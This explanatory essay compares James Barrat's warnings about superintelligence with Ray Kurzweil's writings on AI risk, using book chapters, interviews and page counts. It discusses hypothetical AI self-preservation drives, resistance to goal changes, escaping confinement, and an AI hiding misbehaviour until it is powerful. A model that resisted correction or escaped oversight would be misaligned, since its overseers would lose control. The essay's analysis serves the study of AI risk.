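# James Barrat's criticism of how Ray Kurzweil treats AI risk

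## What Barrat charges, and why

James Barrat accuses Ray Kurzweil of promoting the promise of advanced AI while saying little about its dangers. Barrat is an American documentary filmmaker who has worked for National Geographic, the BBC, the Discovery Channel and public television. His book for general readers, *Our Final Invention* (October 2013), argues that artificial intelligence could drive humanity to extinction, and probably will unless people start preparing very carefully. Kurzweil is an American inventor and futurist who made his case for a transformed human future in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). A Cato Institute review of one of his later books describes him as a principal researcher and "AI visionary" at Google who has worked on AI for 61 years.

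The Singularity is Kurzweil's name for a period around 2045 when technological change becomes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. Other writers use the word differently. He expects it to come from three overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he shortens to GNR. By "robotics" he mainly means strong AI, his term for machine intelligence at or above the human level. A superintelligence is an intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field.

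The supposed route from one to the other is the intelligence explosion, an idea the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. A powerful AI whose goals conflict with human welfare is called an unfriendly AI, whether or not anyone intended the conflict. Barrat mostly fears unintended conflicts.

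### The interviews of 2000

Barrat came to the subject through a documentary he was working on in 2000 about Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He interviewed Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, whose work had inspired Kubrick. *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention* (Danaylov, 2013) reports that the conversation with Clarke completely changed Barrat's view of AI. "Before, I had been drunk with AI's potential," Barrat writes early in *Our Final Invention*, a line that John (2016) quotes at the start of a critical review, *James Barrat's "Our Final Invention"*.

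Barrat describes the interviews in an author's statement that Thomas Dunne Books published with *Our Final Invention* (2013). He recalls that Kurzweil and Brooks were "casually optimistic" about sharing the planet with intelligent machines, which both men thought inevitable. "It won't be some alien invasion of robots coming over the hill," Kurzweil told him, "because they'll be made by us." Clarke was less sure. He thought it "just a matter of time before machines dominate mankind" and said, "Intelligence will win out."

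Kurzweil's answer was about where the machines come from, while Clarke's was about who would be more capable once they arrived. Barrat sided with Clarke, and he spends much of his first chapter trying to show that a machine's origin tells you very little about how it will treat its makers. But the exchange is weak evidence of what Kurzweil thinks. It is one sentence from an interview that was thirteen years old when the book came out, and in the meantime Kurzweil had written about the dangers at much greater length.

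### The charge

Barrat mostly shares Kurzweil's dates but disagrees with him about the outcome, according to 33rd Square's *James Barrat on Our Final Invention* (2013). In Mountain Beltway's *A conversation with James Barrat* (2017), he recalled polling some AI makers, whose average estimate for human-level AI was 2045. His own estimate was "about 2030", for which he cited Kurzweil. His criticism depends on the forecast being roughly right, because a popular author who hurried past the dangers of strong AI would do no great harm if it were centuries away.

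Barrat objects to what Kurzweil does with the forecast. In a passage of the book that readers have posted on Goodreads, he introduces Kurzweil as an "accomplished inventor, author, and Singularity pitchman". The word "pitchman" sums up the charge that Kurzweil dwells on the Singularity's benefits and leaves others to find the faults. Barrat's tone is similar in his chapter on Good, where he refers to "optimists like Ray Kurzweil".

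The closest Barrat's opening chapter comes to criticizing how much space Kurzweil gives to danger is a remark that names nobody. Barrat says his readers may have heard doomsday warnings about nanotechnology and genetic engineering, two of the three technologies in Kurzweil's GNR, and may have wondered, as he has, about "the omission of AI in this lineup". The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who later endorsed Barrat's book, had already complained of the same imbalance in Kurzweil's book in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005).

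The main evidence is chapter 8 of *The Singularity Is Near*, the only one of the book's nine chapters that Kurzweil devotes to the hazards of new technology. Its title is "The Deeply Intertwined Promise and Peril of GNR", but writers who cite it often replace "and" with "versus". The phrase "Promise Versus Peril" appears only in a subheading. The exact title matters because Kurzweil uses "intertwined" to claim that the benefits and dangers come from the same technologies, so nobody can simply take the first and decline the second. As "GNR" indicates, AI shares the chapter with genetics and nanotechnology.

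On this view, the pitchman is selling merger, Kurzweil's expectation that people will join their brains to AI and become partly nonbiological. In the questions and answers on the book's website, Kurzweil describes the result of the Singularity as an "intimate merger". A critic might count this as part of the sales talk because someone who expects to become part of the superintelligence has much less reason to fear it.

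The clearest comparisons of the two books as wholes come from reviewers. Danaylov called *Our Final Invention* the most thorough "anti-*The Singularity is Near*" book he had read. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, reviewed it for Scientific American in October 2013 and welcomed it as a counterpoint to Kurzweil, who in his opinion admits the risks but in too cheerful a tone. Baum was not neutral, since he disclosed that he knew Barrat and that the book cites his research. Still, his version of the criticism is the more defensible one, because it accuses Kurzweil of misplaced emphasis and not of silence. Baum also complained that Barrat spends too little of the book, about half a chapter by his count, on what anyone could do about the problem.

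Barrat's criticism extends well beyond Kurzweil. A short review of *Our Final Invention* on ProQuest quotes his judgment that "the failure to explore and monitor the threat is almost society-wide". In Miller (2013), *Artificial intelligence*, a Washington Post column, Barrat says that the dozens of people in the field he spoke to all knew about the risk of runaway AI, but none of them spent any time on it. He attributes this to normalcy bias, the assumption that what has never happened probably won't. Kurzweil stands out because the public reads him. Miller first encountered these ideas in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, and he calls Kurzweil "America's uber-optimist".

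### Why the omission matters to Barrat

Barrat's argument that the danger is large begins with speed. He opens the book with a story about an AI that its makers call the Busy Child. It runs on a supercomputer and rewrites its own program, and each rewrite takes a few minutes and makes it 3 percent more intelligent. These gains compound, and two days later it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human. The arithmetic holds up, since a thousandfold gain at 3 percent a time takes about 234 rewrites, or roughly one every twelve minutes over two days. But Barrat assumes the 3 percent. If each improvement were harder to find than the last, the same machine might take years to get that far, or stall, and its makers would have time to notice trouble and respond.

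Barrat emphasizes a condition that Good attached to the idea. In the chapter that io9 published as *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, he points out that people who quote Good's line about the last invention man need ever make tend to drop its ending, which requires that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat had always grouped Good with Kurzweil, but he found that Good had changed his mind. Good's 1965 paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, which his longtime assistant Leslie Pendleton passed on to Barrat, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines from taking over. The note is evidence of one man's opinion and gives competition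 as the only reason for it, so it is limited support for Barrat's argument.

To explain what a self-improving machine would do, Barrat borrows from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who predicts that self-aware, self-improving systems will develop four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Nobody has to program these in. They arise because a capable system will try to avoid predictable obstacles to its goal, whatever that goal is. A robot whose only purpose is to play chess can't win games once someone has switched it off, so staying on serves its purpose. So does having more computing power, more energy or a spare copy of itself. Barrat extends self-preservation much further. He argues that a machine with resources to spare might act against threats before they arise, and that it would count people among those threats because they could switch it off.

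Barrat thinks a superintelligence could harm people without hating them. He scorns the malevolent computers of film and compares a superintelligence to a hurricane, which bears no malice toward the people in its path. People likewise plow up the dens of field mice without consulting or disliking the mice. He thinks it is as irrational to expect affection from a machine as to expect hatred. Human empathy evolved because it benefited the creatures that had it, and a machine will have no such history.

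Barrat also answers here what Kurzweil told him in 2000. If you woke up in a prison guarded by mice and learned that they had created you, he asks, would you adore them for it? He argues that an AI will feel no gratitude for its existence "unless gratitude is in its programming". If Barrat is right, the fact that we made an AI is reassuring only to the extent that its makers know how to build in the right attitude. Miller reports that when Barrat pressed researchers who assumed they could do this, most admitted that it was wishful thinking.

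People usually learn to handle a dangerous technology by having accidents with it, but Barrat doesn't believe that will work with AI. Once a machine is far more intelligent than its makers, it has reason to resist any change to its goals, so it has to be made friendly beforehand. Confinement would have to work every time, because the humans "have to lose just once" for the machine to escape. Barrat compares AI to nuclear fission, whose power most people could not imagine before 1945. He says that with AI "we're in the 1930s right now", and that humanity is unlikely to survive another introduction that abrupt.

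These steps explain why Barrat treats Kurzweil's optimistic tone as a serious fault. If the work has to be finished before the first superintelligence exists, and that could be a couple of decades away, then only the years before it count. Barrat thinks an author who spends those years telling a very large readership that things will probably turn out well is wasting time that nobody can get back. This conclusion depends on the intelligence explosion being fast. A slow one would provide warnings and partial failures to learn from, so optimistic books would do less harm.

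### Marcus's doubt about the drives

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, disputed the second step. In an October 2013 New Yorker essay, which the Oxford Martin School reposted, he called it a "glib presumption" that a machine smart enough to play chess might also want to build a spaceship. He doubted that self-preservation and resource acquisition are inherent in every sufficiently complex system with a goal. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played grandmaster chess, had never shown any tendency to acquire anything.

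Deep Blue is weak evidence, however. Omohundro qualifies his claim with "if it is smart enough", and Deep Blue had no model of anything beyond the board, so it could not work out that a power switch affected its chess. Marcus's objection to the word "inherent" is stronger. Barrat himself says that a machine would go to ridiculous lengths "without meticulous, countervailing instructions", which makes the drives a default that good design might override. The disagreement is then about how hard such instructions are to write and whether anyone will write them in time.

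Marcus went on to concede most of what Barrat needs for his argument, and concluded that "Barrat is right to ask". He wrote that machines' goals could change as they get smarter, and that once computers can reprogram and improve themselves, the risk that they will outwit people in a contest over resources "cannot simply be dismissed". Omohundro describes a different mechanism, in which the goal stays the same and the trouble comes from how the machine pursues it. Marcus expected human-level AI to take at least twice as long as Kurzweil's estimate of two decades or less, but thought that in a century nobody would much care about the date.

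### Barrat's later writing

Barrat reissued *Our Final Invention* in 2023 with a new preface. He was pleased that many AI researchers had joined in the warnings, but said he was frightened. He was now angry at the technology executives who were releasing large language models to the public with little control. Kurzweil remained in the book, which still has chapters called "The Law of Accelerating Returns" and "The Singularitarian". Both titles echo headings in his *The Singularity Is Near*.

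His next book, *The Intelligence Explosion*, came out in September 2025. Steve Tarter's podcast notes on the book list its five main points, from the faults of generative AI, through the push for human-level systems, to the ways a superintelligence could overpower humanity. Clarke appears again, this time for the remark that humans steer the future because they are the most intelligent beings on the planet, and that something more intelligent would probably take control. Kurzweil does not appear in the five points. Barrat's remedies there are oversight, regulation and transparency, which are demands on companies and governments more than on a futurist.

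## What Kurzweil says should be done about AI risk

Kurzweil set out his views on managing dangerous technology in a long public argument with Bill Joy, a cofounder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. When they met in the autumn of 1998, Kurzweil gave Joy part of the manuscript of his next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which he foresaw people gaining near immortality by becoming one with robotic technology. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a cover story for Wired magazine, Joy (2000) recalled that the manuscript alarmed him and that he felt sure Kurzweil "had to be understating the dangers". Barrat made much the same complaint in 2013.

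### Joy's proposal and Kurzweil's reply

Joy worried most about self-replication, because an engineered virus or a nanobot (a robot on the scale of molecules) can copy itself and get out of control, while a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas a small group might misuse GNR with knowledge alone. Joy rejected defensive shields. He thought that an immune system of nanobots guarding the biosphere might attack it, and that shields against the other technologies would be just as dangerous and come too late.

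The remaining option was relinquishment, which means giving up a line of technology because it is too dangerous. Joy wanted to do this "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which led to an international convention in 1972. He accepted that enforcement would require inspections on an unprecedented scale and some loss of privacy and trade secrets.

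Six months later, in *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted most of what Joy had written about the dangers. He said he often ended up defending Joy in debates against people who thought these technologies were impossible. Joy had quoted him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which suggests he did not think the risk was small.

Kurzweil opposed giving up whole fields such as nanotechnology, which he calls broad relinquishment and understood Joy to want. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had gone further and wanted to give up all modern technology. Kurzweil objected first that broad relinquishment would hurt people who are already suffering, since a ban on bioengineering would also block treatments for cancer. He also thought no one could stop nanotechnology by shutting down a single project, because technology in general is shrinking and many separate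 projects are working toward nanotechnology for different reasons. If governments banned it anyway, he expected the work to go underground, where only "less stable, less responsible practitioners" would have the expertise.

Kurzweil (2005) also raised a political objection in chapter 8 of *The Singularity Is Near*, "The Deeply Intertwined Promise and Peril of GNR." He argued that the path to GNR consists of hundreds of small steps, each harmless in itself, so only a worldwide totalitarian state could stop them all. He thought even that would probably fail, because underground work would continue and responsible researchers would lack the tools to build defenses against it.

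The 1972 convention, which Joy cites as a precedent, gives some support to Kurzweil's argument that a ban would drive work underground, though Kurzweil doesn't use it that way. The Soviet Union joined the convention, yet Kurzweil mentions elsewhere in the chapter that Soviet weapons programs were engineering new pathogens. But biology is the easiest case for him, because a small laboratory is easy to hide. Joy pointed out that radioactivity is easy to measure, which helped inspectors monitor nuclear weapons. If strong AI needs large, conspicuous facilities, a ban on it would be easier to enforce than a ban on engineered viruses.

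Kurzweil does accept fine-grained relinquishment, which means giving up only particular dangerous uses of a technology. His main example is a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, under which researchers would agree not to build machines that can replicate in the natural environment. Another is the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which a nanobot has to get the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server, which can withhold them. By 2005 Kurzweil wanted exceptions to the Foresight guideline for defensive nanobots and for probes to other solar systems. These examples all come from genetics and nanotechnology, and he proposes no comparable limit for AI researchers to observe.

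Joy and Kurzweil probably disagreed less than the public debate suggested. Joy told Kurzweil in a private email that he had never meant broad relinquishment, and suggested a ban on self-replicating nanotechnology as the sort of limit he meant. Kurzweil called that "a reasonable guideline", apart from his exceptions. Still, Kurzweil's first reading of Joy's essay was fair, because the essay had proposed limits on the pursuit of knowledge, which go further than a ban on a product.

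### The example of computer viruses

Kurzweil uses the computer virus to show that defenses can keep up with a new danger. It is a nonbiological, self-replicating thing that didn't exist a few decades earlier. When viruses first appeared, some people feared that they would destroy the networks they spread through. Programmers built defenses without a master plan, responding to each new virus as it came and developing rules of thumb for detecting others early. In 2000 Kurzweil put the damage at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit people get from computers and networks. He gave no source for that figure, and when he reused the passage in 2005 he wrote only "a small fraction".

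Joy, who had worked on computer networking for 25 years, had anticipated the comparison. He wrote that replication on a network is a nuisance that at worst takes the network down, while the newer technologies could do great damage in the physical world. Kurzweil thought this difference strengthened his own case. Because computer viruses rarely kill anyone, he argued, more people are willing to release them and the response is fairly relaxed. If a self-replicating technology could kill on a large scale, most virus writers would not release it and everyone else would fight it much harder. He also emphasized that programmers had succeeded against viruses in an unregulated industry, and that they could do so because knowledge about viruses was widely available.

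This is a decent argument about engineered diseases and nanobots, although a single willing terrorist would be enough to cause a disaster. It is much weaker for an AI that directs itself. A computer virus does only what its author wrote, so the programmers fighting it are always more intelligent than it is. They can also usually tolerate some damage from a new virus while they work out how to stop it. An AI that understood the defenses could change its behavior to get past them, and, as Barrat argues, its makers might not get a second chance. Most people's reluctance to kill doesn't protect against this either, because an AI could cause harm that nobody intends.

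Kurzweil concedes part of this in chapter 8, where he writes that people "cannot rely on trial-and-error approaches" to existential risks, meaning dangers to humanity's survival. Programmers developed their defenses against viruses by trial and error.

### The defense program in chapter 8

Kurzweil admits early in the chapter that he was already worried about engineered pathogens in the mid-1980s but left them out of *The Age of Intelligent Machines* because he didn't want to give anyone ideas. Critics complained that the book dwelt on the benefits of technology and ignored its pitfalls, and he now calls that criticism reasonable.

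Kurzweil then goes through a list of existential risks, drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Nuclear war was the first that people created, and it remains possible. He ranks asteroids, particle accelerator accidents, hostile aliens and the chance that we live in a simulation that someone might switch off as low risks, which leaves GNR (genetics, nanotechnology and robotics).

Kurzweil calculates how quickly self-replicating nanobots could destroy life on Earth. Living matter contains about 10^45 carbon atoms, and a nanobot might need 10^6 of them, so 10^39 nanobots would use up everything alive. One nanobot could produce that many in 130 doublings, which would take about three and a half hours at 100 seconds each. In practice the nanobots would need weeks to spread around the world, and people would notice. But an attacker could first spread them very thinly, using one carbon atom in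 every thousand trillion, and then trigger them all at once. About fifty more doublings would consume all living matter in ninety minutes. Nobody could design a defense in that time, so Kurzweil wants a nanotechnology immune system in place before such an attack is possible.

Joy had said that an immune system like this could turn on the world it was meant to protect. Kurzweil answers that the human immune system can turn on the body in autoimmune disease, and that nobody would choose to live without one. He also raises a harder version of the problem in an imaginary conversation at the end of the chapter, where Charles Darwin asks what would happen if a hacker changed the software of the defending nanobots so that they replicated without end. "We'll have to be careful about that, won't we?" Kurzweil replies. He then predicts that software security will be decisive, but he doesn't explain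 how to achieve it.

Kurzweil's view of regulation follows from his belief that defenders are in a race with attackers. He was already saying "This is a race, and there is no alternative" in the Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003). He regards safety rules as a form of fine-grained relinquishment and wants to keep them. But he complains that they slow down the wrong people, because a scientist has to submit a new treatment to the Food and Drug Administration, while a bioterrorist doesn't submit a new virus. The response to the 2003 SARS outbreak encouraged him because researchers sequenced the virus in 31 days, whereas HIV had taken fifteen years.

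Kurzweil's program at the end of the chapter is mostly public health and security policy. He had asked Congress for tens of billions of dollars a year for defensive technologies, with most of the immediate spending going to antiviral medicine. He proposes random blood testing worldwide to catch new pathogens early, faster approval of medical treatments, and stronger international bodies such as the World Health Organization. He accepts that governments will sometimes need to monitor the software running in people's bodies and brains, and admits they could easily abuse this power. He would also increase spending on defenses against nanotechnology and strong AI as each came closer.

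### Why strong AI is the exception

Kurzweil ranks the three dangers by what could protect people from them. He expected nanobots to provide a complete defense against engineered viruses during the 2020s, and strong AI to provide one against hostile nanobots. In a talk the following year, Kurzweil (2006) stated the general rule that the solution has to be more intelligent than the threat. This rule is no help against a hostile superintelligence. He told the audience that if a system is more intelligent than you and bent on destroying you, "there is really not much you can do about it".

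The same problem comes up in the questions and answers on the book's website. Asked what would protect people from a pathological AI, Kurzweil replies that it "would have to be a yet more intelligent AI". The questioner compares this to the story of a world that rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, and so on. Kurzweil refers the questioner to chapter 8.

The defense against nanotechnology has the same weakness, because it depends on strong AI being friendly. In a conversation at the end of the chapter, Kurzweil reassures a character called Molly that strong AI will keep the defenses ahead of malevolent nanobots. Ned Ludd, the legendary machine breaker, adds, "Assuming it's on our side," and the chapter ends with Kurzweil's reply, "Indeed."

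Kurzweil makes two admissions about strong AI in the body of the chapter. In the passage on unfriendly AI, he writes, "Inherently there will be no absolute protection against strong AI." By itself that concedes little, since hardly any technology comes with absolute protection. The other admission, in the last item of his defense program, is much more serious. He says that the rest of the program will be inadequate against a pathological AI and that "there is no purely technical strategy that is workable in this area". He reasons that a greater intelligence will always find a way around measures designed by a lesser one.

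That is a good reason to distrust barriers. The broadcast architecture can stop a nanobot only because the nanobot isn't intelligent enough to get the codes some other way. But it is a weaker objection to the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher whose proposals for "friendly AI" Kurzweil discusses. Yudkowsky wanted to design an AI that would stay friendly even when it could rewrite itself. If that succeeded, the machine would have no reason to look for a way around its own goals. Kurzweil objects more specifically that nobody can yet guarantee success. He also repeats Yudkowsky's warning that a self-improving AI cannot be recalled, so its designers have to "get it right the first time". Anyone who accepts that warning has a strong reason to make research on such a design the priority, which Kurzweil doesn't do.

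Kurzweil's main strategy is to promote liberty, tolerance, and respect for knowledge and diversity in society now, so that the AI that grows out of it will reflect those values. He writes, "If this sounds vague, it is," and calls the strategy "certainly not foolproof". He bases it on his expectation that humans will merge with AI, so strong AI will share our values "because it will be us".

Kurzweil also favors developing AI in an open free market, where each small advance has to win acceptance, because he thinks technology developed this way is most likely to embody widely held values. The best argument for this is that users constantly correct developers who release small improvements, and no single group's mistakes or ambitions decide the outcome. A secret government program would get no such correction. Kurzweil argues that secret programs, together with the underground development he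 thinks inevitable, would probably allow the dangerous applications to dominate. He favors decentralized technology in general because a failure in one part does less damage, as when the internet routes information around a broken link.

However, a market can weed out only the faults that buyers can see. Buyers would soon abandon an AI that gave useless answers, but they would have no reason to abandon one that behaved well until it was powerful enough to do otherwise. Joy, unlike Kurzweil, thought that commerce was part of the danger. Companies were developing GNR under competitive pressure, he wrote, and "there is no profit in publicizing the dangers". Kurzweil's chapter contains little evidence that would settle this disagreement for a technology whose worst failure might come without warning.

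### His statements from 2014 to 2024

Kurzweil continued to oppose any general halt to AI and to expect a good outcome, but his use of safety guidelines changed. In 2005 he proposed formal guidelines as his answer to the risks of genetics and nanotechnology, but he thought they couldn't handle strong AI. By 2017 they were a main part of his answer to AI risk as well.

Kurzweil wrote an article called *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence* in December 2014. TIME's page of his articles, *Ray Kurzweil*, summarizes it as "Two great thinkers see danger in AI. Here's how to make it safe." Magazine editors often write such lines, so they are weak evidence of his own tone, but the title fits the reputation Barrat had given him the year before.

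Kurzweil gave more detail in a 2017 interview, which the Council on Foreign Relations published as *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*. He began his comments on regulation with almost the same line he had given Barrat in 2000: "This is not an alien invasion of intelligent machines from Mars." He then recommended following the example of Asilomar, the California conference center where biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in the 1970s. A meeting there on the ethics of AI had just produced a first set of principles, and he wanted such guidelines to become law. He also favored open-source data and algorithms. He said that banning AI or slowing it down was "not the right approach", but also that he worried about existential risks and was less optimistic about avoiding "difficult episodes" than about surviving them.

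Kurzweil claimed in the interview that abuse of biotechnology, accidental or deliberate, had not yet harmed anyone. His own chapter 8 mentions deaths in gene-therapy trials, though he might not count those as abuse. A bigger problem is that the biologists' rules included physical and biological containment, and Kurzweil had argued in 2005 that an intelligent system would easily overcome such barriers. Guidelines can still help by making AI developers more careful, but they leave open his earlier question of what would restrain the AI itself.

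In March 2023 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) explained why he hadn't signed. He found the criterion "too vague to be practical" and thought that anyone who paused might fall far behind companies or countries that didn't. He also didn't want to hold up progress in medicine and renewable energy. He called safety "a critical issue" but believed there were more tailored ways to deal with it.

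This is mostly the argument he had made against Joy, applied to a much smaller proposal. In chapter 8 he had allowed for "well-defined and targeted temporary moratoriums" and gave the ten-month moratorium in genetics as his example. His complaint about vagueness is consistent with that, but his worry about falling behind is harder to reconcile with it, because a rival could ignore a well-defined moratorium as easily as a vague one. The letter doesn't specify the more tailored measures.

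*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) is more specific about how AI could go wrong. According to the Cato Institute review, Kurzweil separates misuse, in which people deliberately use an obedient AI to cause harm, from two kinds of misalignment. In outer misalignment, the programmers' instructions don't match what they want. In inner misalignment, the AI learns harmful methods of reaching its goal. Kurzweil recommends the principles from the 2017 meeting and a pledge against weapons that select and attack targets without human control, though he acknowledges that the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel have not taken the pledge. The reviewer, who shares Kurzweil's dislike of precautionary regulation, still worried that his approach might be naive. He noted that Kurzweil expects AI to make nuclear command systems safer but doesn't address the risk that an advanced AI could start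 a nuclear war.

That June, Kurzweil (2024) acknowledged in *The Promise and Peril of AI* that an AI general enough to stop an attack could also be used to carry one out. Darwin's question about hacked nanobots had raised a similar problem in 2005, but this time the problem applied to AI, which was supposed to keep the other defenses ahead of threats.

He was more relaxed in a radio interview the same month, Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). Asked whether AI needed checks and balances, he said "we do need some more guidelines", and that anyone of unsound mind with a lot of intelligence could be a problem. He also said the big companies put more effort into avoiding problems than into creating new developments, but gave no figures. He thought they had a strong motive to be careful because they would be liable for any great harm.

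Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harms that they could be made to pay for, but the largest harms would cost more than any company could pay. In a paper on regulating nanotechnology, which Joy cited in a footnote to his 2000 essay, David Forrest observed that no developer could ever cover the cost of destroying the biosphere. An AI company likewise could not cover the cost if its product caused human extinction.

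## Is Kurzweil's treatment of AI risk brief and reassuring?

Barrat's complaint could mean that Kurzweil ignores the risk from AI, that he gives it too little space, or that he draws too comforting a conclusion about it. One of these claims could be true and the others false. A few quotations are enough to check whether Kurzweil ignores the risk, but checking how much space he gives it requires a page count, and judging his conclusion requires examining his reasons for it.

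### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil acknowledges the risk. In chapter 8 of *The Singularity Is Near*, he writes that unfriendly AI will be "an even more compelling existential risk" than self-replicating nanobots, which he calculates could consume all living matter. In his talk the next year, Kurzweil (2006) called it "the most daunting challenge" and asked what would protect people from a rogue intelligence greater than their own. When Fortune (2017) asked him about Elon Musk's warning that AI threatens humanity's existence, he listed AI with biotechnology and nanotechnology as "potentially existential risks".

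Kurzweil has also objected for years to his reputation as an optimist. In his 2000 reply to Joy, he wrote that people often cast him as the optimist who counters Joy's pessimism, although he shared Joy's concerns about self-replication and had helped bring them to Joy's attention. Five years later he observed that he was still known as a "technology optimist", despite the time he had spent defending Joy's warnings against skeptics. In the American Foundation for the Blind's *An Oral History Interview with Ray Kurzweil, Part 3 of 4*, he says that *The Age of Spiritual Machines* talked about the dangers, "although it's considered an optimistic book", and that he doesn't expect technology to lead to utopia.

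This is a fair answer to anyone who accuses Kurzweil of silence, but it is weaker than it looks. His whole forecast requires these technologies to work, so when he tells a skeptic that a murderous nanobot is feasible, he is defending the forecast as well as the warning. He can do that without thinking that anyone should be much more worried than they are.

Most of Kurzweil's examples of danger also aren't about AI. In the AFB interview he talks about the world wars, spam, software viruses and a terrorist who designs a biological virus, but not about a hostile AI. The 2000 essay does raise the problem, in a single question about robots more intelligent than people: "who's to say that we can count on them to remain reliably friendly". He then moves on to pathogens and nanobots without answering it.

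### Counting the pages

In the table of contents that Kurzweil published for the 2005 book, chapter 8 starts on page 391 and chapter 9 on page 427, so chapter 8 is 36 pages long. That is about 7.4 percent of the main text, which runs from the prologue to the epilogue and ends on page 488. Three of the other eight chapters are shorter and five are longer.

 

Seven percent is not damning in itself, because there is no standard for how much of such a book should be about danger. A book that predicts an enormous change has to spend most of its length showing that the change is possible, and Barrat's own argument depends on that part being right. Kurzweil also discusses danger outside chapter 8, for instance in a few pages on future warfare in chapter 6.

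The figure for AI alone is far smaller. Two subsections of chapter 8 have AI in their titles. "Strong AI" is one paragraph in the section that starts on page 408, and "Protection from 'Unfriendly' Strong AI" is three short paragraphs on page 420. Together they have fewer than 400 words, and the last item of the defense program, on page 424, adds about 200. Including the scattered sentences on AI elsewhere in the chapter, the total is less than two pages out of 488, or under half of 1 percent.

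The count excludes the Chapter 5 subsection "Runaway AI" because in the 2006 talk Kurzweil used "runaway" for the idea that strong AI could rapidly improve its own capabilities, which is as much a part of his forecast as a warning. The subsection opens a 40-page account of strong AI that also covers its history, its techniques and its uses in medicine, finance and war. Kurzweil thus gives at least twenty times as many pages to how AI works and what it can do as to how it might turn against people.

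### Scenarios for everything but AI

Hibbard noticed in October 2005 that Kurzweil treats AI risk differently from other risks, as well as more briefly. The section "... and Dangers", on pages 397 to 400, describes dangerous scenarios for genetic engineering and nanobots but none for AI, which Hibbard found "puzzling". Kurzweil's brief treatment of AI risk comes later, on page 420.

Kurzweil describes the dangers of biotechnology and nanotechnology in more detail than those of AI. For biology, he cites Dark Winter, a war game at Johns Hopkins University in which a smallpox attack on three American cities could kill a million people, and a 2001 Australian experiment that accidentally produced a mousepox virus the vaccine couldn't stop. For nanotechnology, he gives the gray goo calculation and three variants from the researcher Robert Freitas, in which nanobots feed on carbon in the oceans,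 on airborne dust or on rocks. He writes more about runaway nanobots in these pages than about hostile AI in the whole chapter.

Barrat's Busy Child scenario shows readers how AI could cause harm, and so where someone might prevent it, whatever one thinks of its 3 percent figure. Kurzweil tells readers that a hostile superintelligence would be the worst of the three dangers, but not how a machine could become hostile when nobody meant it to.

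Kurzweil could have described how strong AI might fail, even though little was known about it in 2005. He does say that it was "infeasible today" to devise strategies guaranteeing that future AI would have human values. But he also estimated how many carbon atoms a self-replicating nanobot would contain, although nobody had built one.

Kurzweil was also more willing to ask for specific precautions in biology than in AI. Hibbard points out that in the month of his review, Kurzweil and Joy published a New York Times article opposing publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome. Hibbard thought AI more dangerous than any virus and wanted collectively agreed regulation of it. He complained that Kurzweil's chapter of replies to critics considers only whether regulation would slow technology down, not whether AI needs it. The contents page partly supports this complaint. It lists fourteen criticisms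 that Kurzweil answers in the chapter, including doubts about software, quantum computing and God, but no heading is about AI being dangerous.

Kurzweil's defenders can truthfully say that he wrote a whole chapter on risk, but that chapter covers genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR). Robotics, which includes AI, gets the smallest share of the chapter even though Kurzweil considers it the hardest of the three to defend against, so critics can also truthfully say that he wrote almost nothing on AI risk.

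### The chapter in the 2024 book

The proportion hardly changed in nineteen years. The contents page of Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* puts the chapter "Peril" on pages 267 to 286, which is 20 of the 292 pages before the appendix, or 6.8 percent. "Life Is Getting Exponentially Better" has 84 pages. AI again shares its chapter, this time with three other threats. Honigmann's (2024) Spectator review, *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds*, lists them as nuclear war, new biochemical threats and nanotechnology.

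Kurzweil writes about AI more concretely than he did in 2005, judging by the excerpt he adapted for TIME. In it, he admits that people won't be able to understand most of a superintelligent AI's decisions, even if it explains them. He describes research on "eliciting latent knowledge", which tries to make an AI report everything relevant that it knows instead of what it thinks the questioner wants to hear. He also warns that military powers have strong incentives to race for superintelligence, and that racing makes them more likely to neglect safety. Barrat would agree with all of this.

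The excerpt nevertheless ends much as the 2005 chapter does. Kurzweil repeats his earlier argument about the market and concludes that "we should be cautiously optimistic". Honigmann found the optimism unconvincing and called the book's extrapolations "Panglossian", but his reasons were political. He thought Kurzweil was too ready to trust the rich to share the benefits and governments to cope well with the people who lose out. These objections are compatible with the machines themselves being safe.

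### How safety writers judge the tone

People who work on AI safety have mostly criticized Kurzweil for his conclusion, but they disagree about how bad it is. Luke Muehlhauser praised Barrat's book in a review but wrote that Kurzweil was "no Pollyanna". At the time, Muehlhauser headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI safe. The review ran on Kurzweil's website, which is a reason to discount the defense of Kurzweil a little. Still, the head of such an institute would normally want the public to be more worried, so he had little to gain by defending a famous optimist. Louie Helm, his colleague at MIRI, was harsher and endorsed the charge that Kurzweil minimizes the danger.

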